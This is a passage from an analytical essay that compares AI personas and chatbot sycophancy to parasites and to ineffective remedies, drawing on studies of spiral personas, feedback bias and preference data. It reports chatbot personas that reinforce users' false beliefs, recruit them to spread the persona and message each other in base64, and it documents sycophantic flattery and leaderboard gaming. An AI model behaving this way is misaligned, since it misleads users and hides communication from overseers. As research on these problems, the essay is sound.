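where $N$ is the number of hosts available to infect, $b$ is the rate of transmission to each, $d$ is the death rate from other causes, $v$ is the extra death rate due to the parasite, and $c$ is the recovery rate. If harm brought the parasite no advantage, selection would push $v$ to zero. But multiplying faster inside the host often raises both $b$ and $v$, so the most successful parasite may be moderately harmful.

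The myxoma virus is the classic case. The strain that Australia released against rabbits in 1950 killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, strains that killed 70–95% had become the most common, because their hosts lived longer and remained infectious.

How a parasite spreads also affects how much harm natural selection favours. In a 1993 paper, Allen Herre compared the nematode worms that infect 11 species of Panamanian fig wasp. In some species, a single mother usually lays her eggs in each fig, so the worms can infect only her offspring and depend on her having many. In others, several mothers share a fig, and the worms can spread to another mother's offspring. Herre found that the worms did more harm in the species that shared figs.

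*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, applies this reasoning to AI personas, the characters that chatbots adopt in conversation. Douglas argues that the parasite would be the pattern of text that gets passed on, and the persona only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a harmful pattern. Douglas expects the harm to depend on how the pattern spreads.

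| Route | What the pattern needs | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | A user who keeps coming back | Lower |
| A user who posts on its behalf | A user who functions long enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters future training data | An upload, after which the user no longer matters | Potentially highest |
| One model to another | No human at all | No selection against harm, so unclear |

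The second row is less certain than it looks. Paul Ewald argued in 1983 that diseases carried by insects can spread even when they leave people bedridden, because the insects carry them to other people. By the same logic, these diseases should do little harm to the insects. A user who posts on behalf of a persona is in the position of both the patient and the insect, so parasitology gives no clear prediction of whether that user should suffer more or less. Douglas recognises part of this difficulty, noting that a visibly unwell person makes a poor evangelist but that a breakdown may attract attention.

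### The spiral personas

These ideas about personas came in response to an odd episode. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes how, from early April 2025, a wave of Reddit users announced that their chatbot had "awakened". Most had been using GPT-4o. The awakened persona usually had a name and talked about its own consciousness, recursion and something called the Spiral. On these users' accounts, posts about their earlier interests gave way to posts largely written by the chatbot.

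Some of these users published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. When Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, about half worked. Others made "spores", longer files for recreating a particular persona, or manifestos they hoped would enter the training data of future models. Some users pasted messages back and forth so that two chatbots could talk. One pair switched to base64, a standard data encoding that most people can't read at sight, and the decoded messages included rules about non-violence and a posting schedule for social media.

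In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 follow-up, Lopez reported that about 30% of cases led to some project of this kind. Users had also carried personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude.

Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, and had logged 115 of them in detail by September 2025. Estimates of the total are guesses, and Lopez's own ranged from about 2,000 to tens of thousands. Lopez judged most cases parasitic, based mainly on whether the persona seemed to reinforce false beliefs, but saw few full conversations and did not examine the users clinically. Lopez regarded psychosis as the exception. Critics of the word "parasitic" point out that many users may have posted deliberately, out of sympathy for what they took to be a suffering mind. Lopez answers that a user's consent doesn't settle whether the relationship harms them.

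The argument that selection was at work had circulated on LessWrong before the wave began. A language model can play many characters. Users publish some of what these characters write, and the published text influences other users and later models. A persona that asks to be shared will leave more text behind than one that asks the user to delete the chat and never mention it, so personas that ask to be shared should become more common over time.

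### Checking the prediction for late 2026

Douglas predicted that strong selection would produce distinct strains, each suited to its own route and audience. Douglas would count it as evidence against strong selection if the phenomenon still had the same dynamics, imagery and audience in late 2026, or if personas mixed several routes.

The prediction has not held up well overall. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, according to Fortune (2026). Posts about the Spiral then dropped sharply, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which cites reporting by The Verge. The same article, from August, also says that about half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still devoted to the subject. That figure may predate the retirement, because Lopez had made a similar count in December 2025. The surviving posts were still about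 the Spiral, whereas Douglas had expected such imagery to drift faster than useful traits like asking to be preserved.

From the start, Lopez's cases often combined seeds, spores, websites and manifestos in a single project. There is also little sign that the posts reached many new hosts. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post that draws on the same Verge report, notes that many of the accounts got little or no engagement. Unread posts might still end up in training data, though.

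Two developments do look a little like new strains. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys a market of apps that offer spiritual awakening through AI, including "higher selves", imitations of famous gurus, astrological oracles and companions for psychedelic trips. These serve different audiences, as the theory would predict. But entrepreneurs designed them, and one of the best known, a chatbot called The Architect, dates from early 2025, so it probably does not descend from the April wave. If its success inspired imitators, then people who want to sell these products are selecting among them.

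The other is Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that emerged among AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where humans could watch but not post. Hyde (2026) reports in *Prophet bots* that the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days of its launch in January. Ideas could be spreading from AI to AI here without the spiral imagery. But Crustafarianism is a new strain only if it inherited something from the old one, and nobody seems to have traced such a link. A model that has read about human religions could invent another when the setting encourages it.

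Douglas allowed that a small phenomenon might take longer to diversify because it would go through few generations. The theory could then still be correct, but by Douglas's own account parasitology would not be much use for predicting what happens next. There has also been no systematic count. Pollak observes that nobody yet has a proper picture of how people use AI for spiritual purposes, so a quiet strain could have gone unnoticed.

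### Objections to the comparison

Developers control most of the environment in which personas are supposed to evolve. They choose the training data, adjust the model's character and can withdraw the model for everyone in a day. The Price equation still applies, because it covers selective breeding as well as natural selection. But predictions about personas should start from what developers are aiming for, just as predictions about next year's show pigeons should start from what the breeders are aiming for.

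Those who take the parasite view seriously reply that filtering is a selection pressure. A developer who removes every persona that mentions spirals leaves the ones that don't, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. Douglas expected such evasion within months of any crackdown, and suggested examining whether it looked like the product of trial and error or of careful reasoning. Evidence of careful reasoning would be a problem for the theory. One commenter on the post argued that a language model can tailor a message to its readers directly, without waiting for selection to improve it. Douglas replied that human culture contains both processes. For example, people devised ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, and kept the ones that did.

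Gradient training also differs from blind mutation. Another commenter argued that personas are by-products of a process that adjusts a network's weights to fit text or earn reward, without reproduction, since copies of the weights contain no errors for selection to act on. This is right about copies of a finished model. In approval training, however, the chatbot produces varied answers and the reward makes some of them more likely, which is a sort of variation and selection. Unlike in biology, where one animal's success does not alter the genes of its neighbours, rewarding a compliment to a poet may change what the model tells an accountant. The objection has less force for seeds and spores, because people copy them as text and the weights stay the same.

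It is unclear, though, what a persona inherits. People can blend two seeds freely, and the model that reads a seed fills in most of the character. Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, according to TechRepublic. That was before the wave, so the model cannot have learned the pattern from the 2025 posts in training. CivAI also points to Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4, when talking to itself, tended to drift towards spiritual themes and sometimes spiral emojis. Many of the resemblances between personas may therefore come from what the models have in common. In the Price equation, these resemblances would belong to the second term, not to selection.

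Researchers could check this by giving ten spores to a fresh model and asking judges who hadn't seen the originals' names to match each resulting persona to its source. Guessing would get one in ten right. A much better score would show that spores carry individual traits, while a score near chance would suggest that the model supplies nearly all of the persona. Users say their own persona survives the move to another model, but they aren't neutral judges because they see it as a friend.

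A simpler explanation involves no evolving personas. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* proposed that vaguely spiritual talk is easy to generate and that some users adore it, so a model trained for upvotes or engagement would learn to produce it when a conversation leaned towards spirituality. The persona would then be a learned behaviour of one model, re-created in each conversation, and should largely vanish with that model. The drop in posts after GPT-4o's retirement fits this explanation well. Seeds that work on other models fit it less well, although a prompt written to produce a mystical character will produce one in most chatbots. This remains a conjecture about GPT-4o's training, since the general tendency also appears in models from other companies.

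All of this evidence comes from people who chose to post. Talkativeness helps a persona spread and also makes it easier to find, so even if models produced secretive and talkative personas equally often, a search of Reddit would turn up almost entirely talkative ones. Lopez also looked in communities devoted to AI sentience, where people have to use similar language to fit in. The sample can show that such cases exist and how they developed, but not what share were harmful. It also can't be used to test whether personas that recruit are worse for their users than personas that stay private, because the private ones are missing.

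## How ineffective remedies become popular

People passed on useless remedies long before they passed on AI personas, and clinical trials can now show which remedies work. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, mention treating leprosy with a drink made of rotting snakes, and syphilis by eating a vulture. They argue that a remedy can spread because it fails, since a patient who stays ill keeps taking it, and more people then see it and try it. Later work adds that patients often credit the wrong treatment, and that those whose treatment failed tend to keep quiet.

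### Copying from the sick

In the model, a sick person uses a remedy where others can see it, and other sick people copy it at a constant rate. They don't first judge whether it works, because to do so they would need to know whether the first patient had the same illness and whether the illness would have passed anyway. Users judge the remedy only by their own progress, and the more slowly they recover, the sooner they give it up. The simplest version covers a single bout of illness and assumes that people stop displaying the remedy once they are well.

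The cultural fitness of a remedy is the average number of new adopters that one user brings in. It equals the rate at which a user converts others, divided by the total rate at which display ends:

$$w = \frac{c}{k + h + m}$$

Here $c$ is the conversion rate, $k$ the recovery rate, $h$ the rate at which users abandon the remedy and $m$ the death rate, all per year. A remedy tends to spread if $w$ is above one and dies out if $w$ is below one.

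Tanaka and colleagues set $c$ to 12, so a sick user converts one person a month. Untreated, the illness lasts two months on average, so $k$ is 6; $m$ is 0.024. Abandonment falls steeply as recovery speeds up, following $h = 40.17\,e^{-k/2}$.

| Remedy | Recovery (k) | Abandonment (h) | Total rate at which display ends | Converts per user (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents recovery | 0 | 40.17 | 40.20 | 0.30 |
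| Useless | 6 | 2.00 | 8.02 | 1.50 |
| Doubles the recovery rate | 12 | 0.10 | 12.12 | 0.99 |

If each user converts one person a month while displaying a remedy, the remedy's cultural fitness is the number of months a user displays it. Users of the useless remedy display it for a month and a half. Users of the effective one recover after about a month and stop displaying it. A remedy that prevented recovery would be displayed longest if patients kept taking it, but they give it up after nine days on average.

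Patients do notice that the useless remedy isn't helping, and about a quarter drop it before they recover, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the effective remedy. But the others keep using it through their extra weeks of illness, which more than makes up for the patients who quit.

Even with a fitness of 1.5, a useless remedy invented by a single person will disappear by chance about two times in three, because the first few users may happen to convert nobody.

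### When effective remedies win

The useless remedy's success depends heavily on the choice of parameters. Tanaka and colleagues set the abandonment curve so that cultural fitness would peak exactly at zero efficacy. With that curve, patients display a remedy longest when they recover in two months, whatever the illness. If the untreated illness lasted four months, a remedy that halved its length would spread best. If it lasted one month, a harmful remedy that doubled its length would spread best.

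Short illnesses that clear up by themselves therefore favour bad remedies. Good remedies do better when patients give up on treatments sooner, because a higher abandonment rate moves peak fitness towards faster recovery. The conversion rate multiplies every remedy's fitness equally, so it affects which remedies survive but not how they rank. At 13 converts a year instead of 12, the effective remedy would spread too.

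A bigger change comes from letting people display the remedy after they recover. Suppose that healthy users convert others at a tenth of the earlier rate, or 1.2 people a year. Cultural fitness becomes

$$w = \frac{c}{k+h+m} + \frac{k}{k+h+m} \times \frac{c'}{h+m'}$$

where $c'$ is the conversion rate in health and $m'$ the death rate in health, 0.016. The new term is the chance that a user recovers, multiplied by the number of people whom a recovered user goes on to convert. The effective remedy now brings in 11.3 converts per user and the useless one only 1.9. The remedy that prevents recovery stays at 0.3, as none of its users get well.

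The figure of 11.3 relies on the generous assumption that satisfied users rarely abandon the effective remedy and so go on displaying it for nearly nine years after they recover. If they displayed it for only ten months after recovering, the effective remedy would only match the useless one.

Recurring illness also helps effective remedies, even if only the sick display them. If the illness returns after an average of six months of health, the effective remedy reaches 15.4 converts per user and the useless one 2.4, because people who trust a remedy go back to it at every bout. Remedies that also prevent relapses are an exception, since their users have fewer occasions to display them.

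A useless remedy is most likely to become popular when the illness strikes once and passes by itself before patients lose faith in the treatment, and when people stop displaying the treatment once they recover. Tanaka and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why useless foods are less common than useless remedies, since hunger comes back every day and lasts until people eat.

This explanation is entirely theoretical. The vulture and the snake drink show that people have tried strange cures, but not that the cures spread because patients stayed ill. The most doubtful assumption is that people copy remedies without judging them. If people strongly preferred to copy remedies that worked, only effective ones would spread. Tanaka and colleagues support the assumption with studies of pottery designs, baby names and dog breeds, but people don't choose any of these to treat an illness. They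 accept that conversation might sometimes cancel the effect, since a patient can ask others whether a remedy worked, but they doubt that the replies would be reliable.

### Belief and misplaced credit

Patients can give unreliable reports even when they are honest. One reason is the placebo effect, in which expecting a treatment to work makes the patient feel better. Hong (2021), in *The Population Dynamics of the Placebo Effect*, models how belief and success build on each other:

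$$E = b + g\,p\,(1 + b), \qquad p = \frac{a + E}{a + 1}$$

The success rate $E$ rises from a baseline $b$ among complete sceptics as people's belief $p$ increases from 0 to 1, and $g$ is the strength of this placebo effect. Belief in turn depends on how many users people observe, each of whom counts in the remedy's favour with weight $a$, and on how often the outcomes they see are good.

If a remedy helps 30% of sceptics, and $g$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.1, its success rate rises over successive generations of patients from 30% to 54%, 68% and 76%, and levels off at 88%. These values assume a very strong placebo effect. If $g$ were 0.1, the rate would level off at 35%. The placebo effect is also most evident in self-reported pain, so it gives little reason to expect the same rise for a broken-leg remedy.

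A new treatment doesn't start with this advantage. If it helps 50% of sceptics, it is better than the old remedy, but it looks worse than the old remedy's 88% success rate. With enough belief, the new treatment would help everybody. In Hong's simulations, the placebo effect mostly protected the existing remedy. It sometimes helped a moderately better new treatment, which gained more from belief once people began to trust it.

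People can come to believe in an ineffective remedy without any placebo effect. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, had people decide when to use a fictitious medicine that did nothing. Participants who thought it had no side effects used it more often, and the more often they used it, the more they believed in it. Someone who treats nearly every case sees plenty of recoveries after treatment and has few untreated cases to compare them with. The survey study *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* similarly found that, across several imaginary illnesses, people wanted to continue a treatment after any improvement, even though the treatment might not have caused it.

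When patients try two treatments in turn, the wrong one may get the credit. Hong (2023), in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies*, supposes that patients switch if the first treatment hasn't worked within a certain time, and credit their recovery to whichever they took last. The next generation starts with each treatment in proportion to how many people credit it. Let $F_1$ be the share who recover in time on the better treatment and $F_2$ the share who do so on the worse one. The share of people who credit the better treatment then settles at

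$$p^* = \frac{1 - F_2}{2 - F_1 - F_2}$$

Suppose recovery takes five days on average with the better treatment and ten with the worse, each with a standard deviation of two days. If patients wait eight days before switching, 93% of them credit the better treatment. If they wait only two days, almost nobody recovers on the first treatment they try, and the figure falls to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

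The worse treatment survives partly because the better one is popular. Most people try the better treatment first, and those who recover most slowly then switch to the worse one and credit it for their recovery. Hong saw something like this during fieldwork among the Nuosu of southwest China. Many people turned to traditional healing after a hospital treatment had brought no visible improvement. They praised the healing ritual and mentioned the hospital only when Hong asked.

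This mistake is less likely when a treatment works fast. Western eye surgery worked almost at once, and in late nineteenth-century southern China it quickly replaced the traditional treatments.

### Who writes the reviews

Honest reports will still mislead readers if the people who write them are the ones who got good results. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) tested for this using 1,359 Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book, 587 of which gave both a weight change and a duration. Among 69 reviewers who had followed the diet for about six months, 64 (93%) reported losing at least 10 kg, compared with 19 of 71 participants (27%) in a clinical trial. The average loss at six months was about 25 kg in the reviews and 7 kg in trials.

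Fake reviews seem unlikely to explain the gap, because they would probably cluster around new editions or marketing campaigns, and the gap was similar throughout 1996 to 2012. The gap also remained when de Barra and colleagues allowed for reviews with figures being slightly more favourable than the rest.

Differences between the two groups are harder to rule out. The trial participants were overweight or obese women who had not reached menopause, whereas anyone could write a review, including people with much more weight to lose. Someone who reviews a diet after six months has also usually stuck to it, while a trial can include people who lapsed. The reviews would still mislead readers about what happens to people who start the diet, but the reason would be that some people quit the diet, rather than that people with poor results didn't write reviews.

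Pregnancy is harder to exaggerate than weight loss. De Barra and colleagues also examined reviews of four herbal or vitamin pills for fertility, none with strong evidence behind it. Of the 190 reviewers who had taken one for about a menstrual cycle, 100 (53%) reported a pregnancy. In a German study of women trying to conceive, 129 of 340 (38%) became pregnant in the first cycle. That study had excluded couples with fertility problems and taught the women to identify their fertile days, so one would expect its rate to be higher.

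The same pattern appears for conventional products that do work. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, de Barra (2017) compared reviews and trials of two products that lower cholesterol. The average change with Benecol was −45 mg/dl in reviews and −14 in trials, and with CholestOff it was −30 and −13. Only 161 of the 908 reviews gave a usable change in total cholesterol, and a person with an impressive result has more reason to quote it. Reviewers may also have started with higher cholesterol than the trial participants, or improved their diet at the same time.

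If reviews distort some products' effects more than others', a worse product can look better. In comparisons with control groups, CholestOff had a slightly larger effect than Benecol, but Benecol looked better in the reviews. The evidence that reviews distorted the two products' effects differently is weak (p = 0.04). De Barra and colleagues had already proved that such reversals are possible. Suppose two treatments each cure 60 patients in 100. The first slightly relieves the other 40, while the second makes them worse. If people report any improvement but don't report getting worse, the first treatment gets 60 glowing reports and 40 lukewarm ones, while the second gets only 60 glowing reports.

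Reviews can affect which diet people choose. In three experiments with about 100 people each, de Barra and colleagues asked participants to choose between two diets after reading reviews of them. Participants strongly preferred a diet with typical Amazon reviews to one whose reviews matched the trial results, even when the reviews differed only in how positive they were. They showed no preference when the reviews differed only in the amount of weight lost.

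These findings seem to conflict with the model of Tanaka and colleagues, in which remedies spread mainly through people who are still ill. Both can be right if people learn about some remedies by watching and about others by being told. A neighbour can see a poultice on someone's arm even if the wearer doesn't want to discuss it, but can read a review only if someone decides to write one.

### From remedies to chatbot answers

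The comparison between flattery and bad medicine is old. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates calls cookery "flattery disguised as medicine", because it aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. He says that if a doctor and a cook competed before children to decide who knows more about food, the doctor would starve. But nobody seems to have applied modern models of how remedies become popular to chatbots in print, so the parallels below are untested.

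The model of Tanaka and colleagues describes optimising for engagement better than optimising for approval, because patients keep using the useless remedy only while they are still ill, not because they like it. Likewise, the user who got incomplete router instructions sends another message. Suppose that after each reply the user either leaves with the problem solved, gives up or asks again. If complete answers solve the problem 80% of the time and drive away 2% of users, the average conversation has 1.2 replies. Vague answers that solve it 30% of the time and drive away 10% lead to 2.5 replies, and useless answers that never solve it and drive away 60% lead to 1.7. A developer who rewarded long conversations would therefore select the vague answers.

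The result could be different if the developer counted visits over a year. People have new problems all the time, so they resemble patients with a recurring illness, who go back to whatever worked. Judging by the model, long-term use may therefore be a safer measure than conversation length, provided users can tell which answers helped them.

That proviso matters because users often have less to go on than patients do. A patient gives up on a remedy after taking it for a while, but a user can click a thumbs-up before trying the advice. Users may therefore judge advice by an early sign instead of its result. De Barra's *Why is folk medical knowledge rarely useful?* describes this habit in more than 3,000 reviews of medical products, where feeling energised after taking a weight-loss pill counted as evidence that it worked. Users could similarly treat feeling understood by a chatbot as evidence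 that its advice is good.

Personal advice is especially hard to check, so users and developers both struggle to detect sycophancy in a single answer, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues point out. Like the theory of animal signals, this suggests that sycophancy should be more common on such topics. An Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, quoted by Willison (2026), provides some evidence for this. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality. This doesn't show that the difficulty of checking was the cause, because people may also ask for affirmation more often on those subjects.

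Failures may also go unreported, as they do with diets. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes an online discussion in which a user said ChatGPT's praise had convinced them that a project would succeed. They later abandoned the project and felt foolish for trusting the praise. If they had given that praise a thumbs-up, their later regret would not have changed the rating.

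Chatbot feedback may not lean towards good outcomes, though, because an annoyed user may be quicker to leave a rating than a contented one. De Barra notes that when experimenters have people pass information along a chain, bad news often survives better than good. Researchers could check which way chatbot feedback leans by following up a random sample of users and comparing how the advice turned out for those who had rated it and those who hadn't.

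Some failures come too late for the user to trace them. Suppose a chatbot gives someone with a sore back exercises that take six weeks to work. After ten days the user loses patience and asks another chatbot, which blames stress and recommends rest. When the pain goes, the user credits the second chatbot, as in Hong's model. Many quarrels and worries also fade by themselves, which makes whatever advice came last look better than it was.

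Other failures never become apparent. A chatbot may agree with someone who wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat, and that person may suffer no consequences for years. In the remedy model, even a useless treatment loses some users because they can feel that they are still ill, but a chatbot may lose no users by telling them a pleasant falsehood about something they never have to test.

### Where the comparison fails

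Remedies spread from person to person, but a developer decides how a chatbot behaves. Whether a style of answer is adopted therefore depends on how well it scores in training or in an A/B test, not on whether each user brings in more than one other. A small company's chatbot can be highly sycophantic even if it wins no new customers. Cultural fitness is a better guide to things that users pass on, such as a favourite prompt or a recommendation to try a particular app.

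The placebo effect also carries over only to some kinds of advice. Encouragement before a job interview may help because the candidate believes it, so some exaggeration could do good, but believing a wrong dose or tax deadline doesn't make it right.

Copying without judgement describes AI development even less accurately. Observers in the remedy model cannot tell what works, but a developer can check answers against known facts, pay experts to review them, or run an A/B test and ask users months later how things turned out. Hong makes a similar point about medicine, where universities and research agencies run controlled trials so that patients don't have to rely on one another's impressions. A developer who trains only on thumbs-up ratings has chosen to skip such checks. This is tempting because ratings arrive within seconds and cost almost nothing, whereas a trial of relationship advice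 might take a year.

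## What clicks, votes and ratings reward

Whether a developer can safely train on clicks, ratings or votes depends first on what earns them. Researchers can study this without training a model, by checking what the most successful posts or answers have in common.

### Clicks

The best comparison between what people click on and what they say they want comes from social media. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply, share the post or spend two minutes on it.

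Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited this ranking in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected, through each user's browser, the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for them. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order.

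The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see more tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own A/B tests, engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site. With political tweets, the company was therefore gaining attention by showing people things they wanted less, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content would predict. But across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a poor proxy for what users wanted mainly when the tweets were political.

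Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy. They re-ranked each person's tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new list contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. The new ranking may therefore have made another problem worse, by showing people more of what they already agreed with. The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from the other side.

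The audit captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the comparison list, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

Field experiments have tested whether feed ranking changes people's attitudes, with mixed results. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, they altered how often 1,256 users of X saw hostile political posts. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about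 two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Removing hostile posts may change attitudes more than removing the algorithm, which also promotes plenty of harmless material.

### Ratings

Developers usually train chatbots on raters' choices rather than on clicks. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to analyse systematically whether these choices favour sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views.

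For each feature $i$, let $\phi_i$ be +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The researchers fitted the model

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly raters favour feature $i$ when the other features are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with scores built from features that people can read. It predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

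Even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was always among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers, but when the user is wrong, they have to choose between a truthful answer and one that matches the user's beliefs.

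Optimisation can amplify a modest six-point advantage. A 56% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, idealised training with that gap would raise the share to 53% at an optimisation pressure of β = 4.

The weights describe associations, and their accuracy depends on GPT-4's labels, including those for which answers were more truthful. If some of the truthfulness labels were wrong, part of the apparent reward for agreement could be a reward for accuracy, or the other way round.

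Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a direct test with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. To produce persuasive sycophantic answers, they told a model to deceive the reader, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and had a reward model choose the best. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, then compared the chosen answer with a paragraph that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong.

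People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Length accounts for some of the 95%, because a full paragraph has an advantage over a single sentence regardless of content.

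The crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's misconception, so the wrong answers did not flatter them. When they chose one, it had most likely fooled them. The experiment therefore shows that raters without access to facts make mistakes that training could exploit, but it doesn't measure how much more they would have favoured agreement if the mistaken belief had been their own.

### When agreement is a mistake

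Many requests for personal advice have no correct answer to check a response against. Cheng and colleagues, who created the ELEPHANT benchmark for such cases, examined 1,404 advice requests from three preference datasets. The answers that people preferred contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, meaning hedged suggestions in place of plain guidance. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it. In a later version of the study, which covered four datasets, preferred answers were again more socially sycophantic, but only slightly.

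The chatbots went further than these preferences would suggest. Cheng and colleagues found that 90% of answers from eight models accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human answers. For example, one user who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies, while a human answer described fear as "a valuable friend".

Raters' choices in these datasets don't explain this difference, and perhaps can't. If nearly every answer accepts the framing, raters rarely get the chance to choose one that questions it.

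A study of agreement must also account for users often being right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model first judge whether each of the user's claims was valid, then rate the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The model's grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples, and the agreed verdicts of five experts on 93% of another 99.

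Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this method to more than 60,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points respectively. For inappropriate agreement, the differences were only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. They conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

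The differences are small partly because, in at least 80% of pairs in each dataset, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. With these ties excluded, the published figures imply the following win rates.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer | Answer that wrongly agreed | Answer that wrongly objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 41% |
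| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

When people did have a choice, those in the first two datasets mildly preferred unwarranted agreement. In HH-RLHF, this preference was almost as strong as the one for agreement in general. People more strongly disliked answers that challenged a valid claim, especially in Chatbot Arena, where such answers lost about three times in four. That dislike is sensible, but a reward model that cannot tell needless objections from necessary ones may learn to give both low scores.

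In Chatbot Arena, voters also favoured agreement more strongly when a user with a valid claim seemed unwilling to hear criticism than when the user invited it. If a user was wrong but open to criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. As stakes went from low to high, the overall preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Because the preference varies with the situation and the dataset, developers can't measure it once and subtract it from all their data.

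These comparisons don't control for length or tone, so an answer that wrongly agreed may have won for some other reason. The grading is also uncertain. Two other language models graded some of the same pairs, and any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (one answer was more agreeable, or the answers tied) only 54–61% of the time. By all three sets of grades, people still preferred the more agreeable answer on average in every dataset.

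### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which gives each chatbot a score that accounts for the strength of its opponents. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

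Visitors can ask anything, so developers can't simply train a model to memorise a fixed set of questions. But visitors don't have to check the answers, so an answer can win a vote by making a good impression. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), members of the Arena team added answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, much as Sharma and colleagues had used features to explain ratings. Length had by far the largest effect, followed by smaller effects from headings, lists and bold type. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This correction may go too far, because a longer answer can win by being more informative.

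The evidence that flattery wins votes is less direct. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. If agreeableness itself caused those wins, which nobody has shown, a model that was always the more agreeable of the two would gain about 60 rating points.

A dispute in April 2025 made the influence of style much clearer. Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena, putting it second. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the public release and tended to give long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its contests and changed their rules. When they tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd.

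The gap between the two versions suggests that a developer can gain a great deal by tailoring a model to voters. It is unclear how much of the gain came from flattery, because the experimental version also differed in length and formatting, and perhaps in other ways that Meta did not disclose.

### Choosing the most popular version

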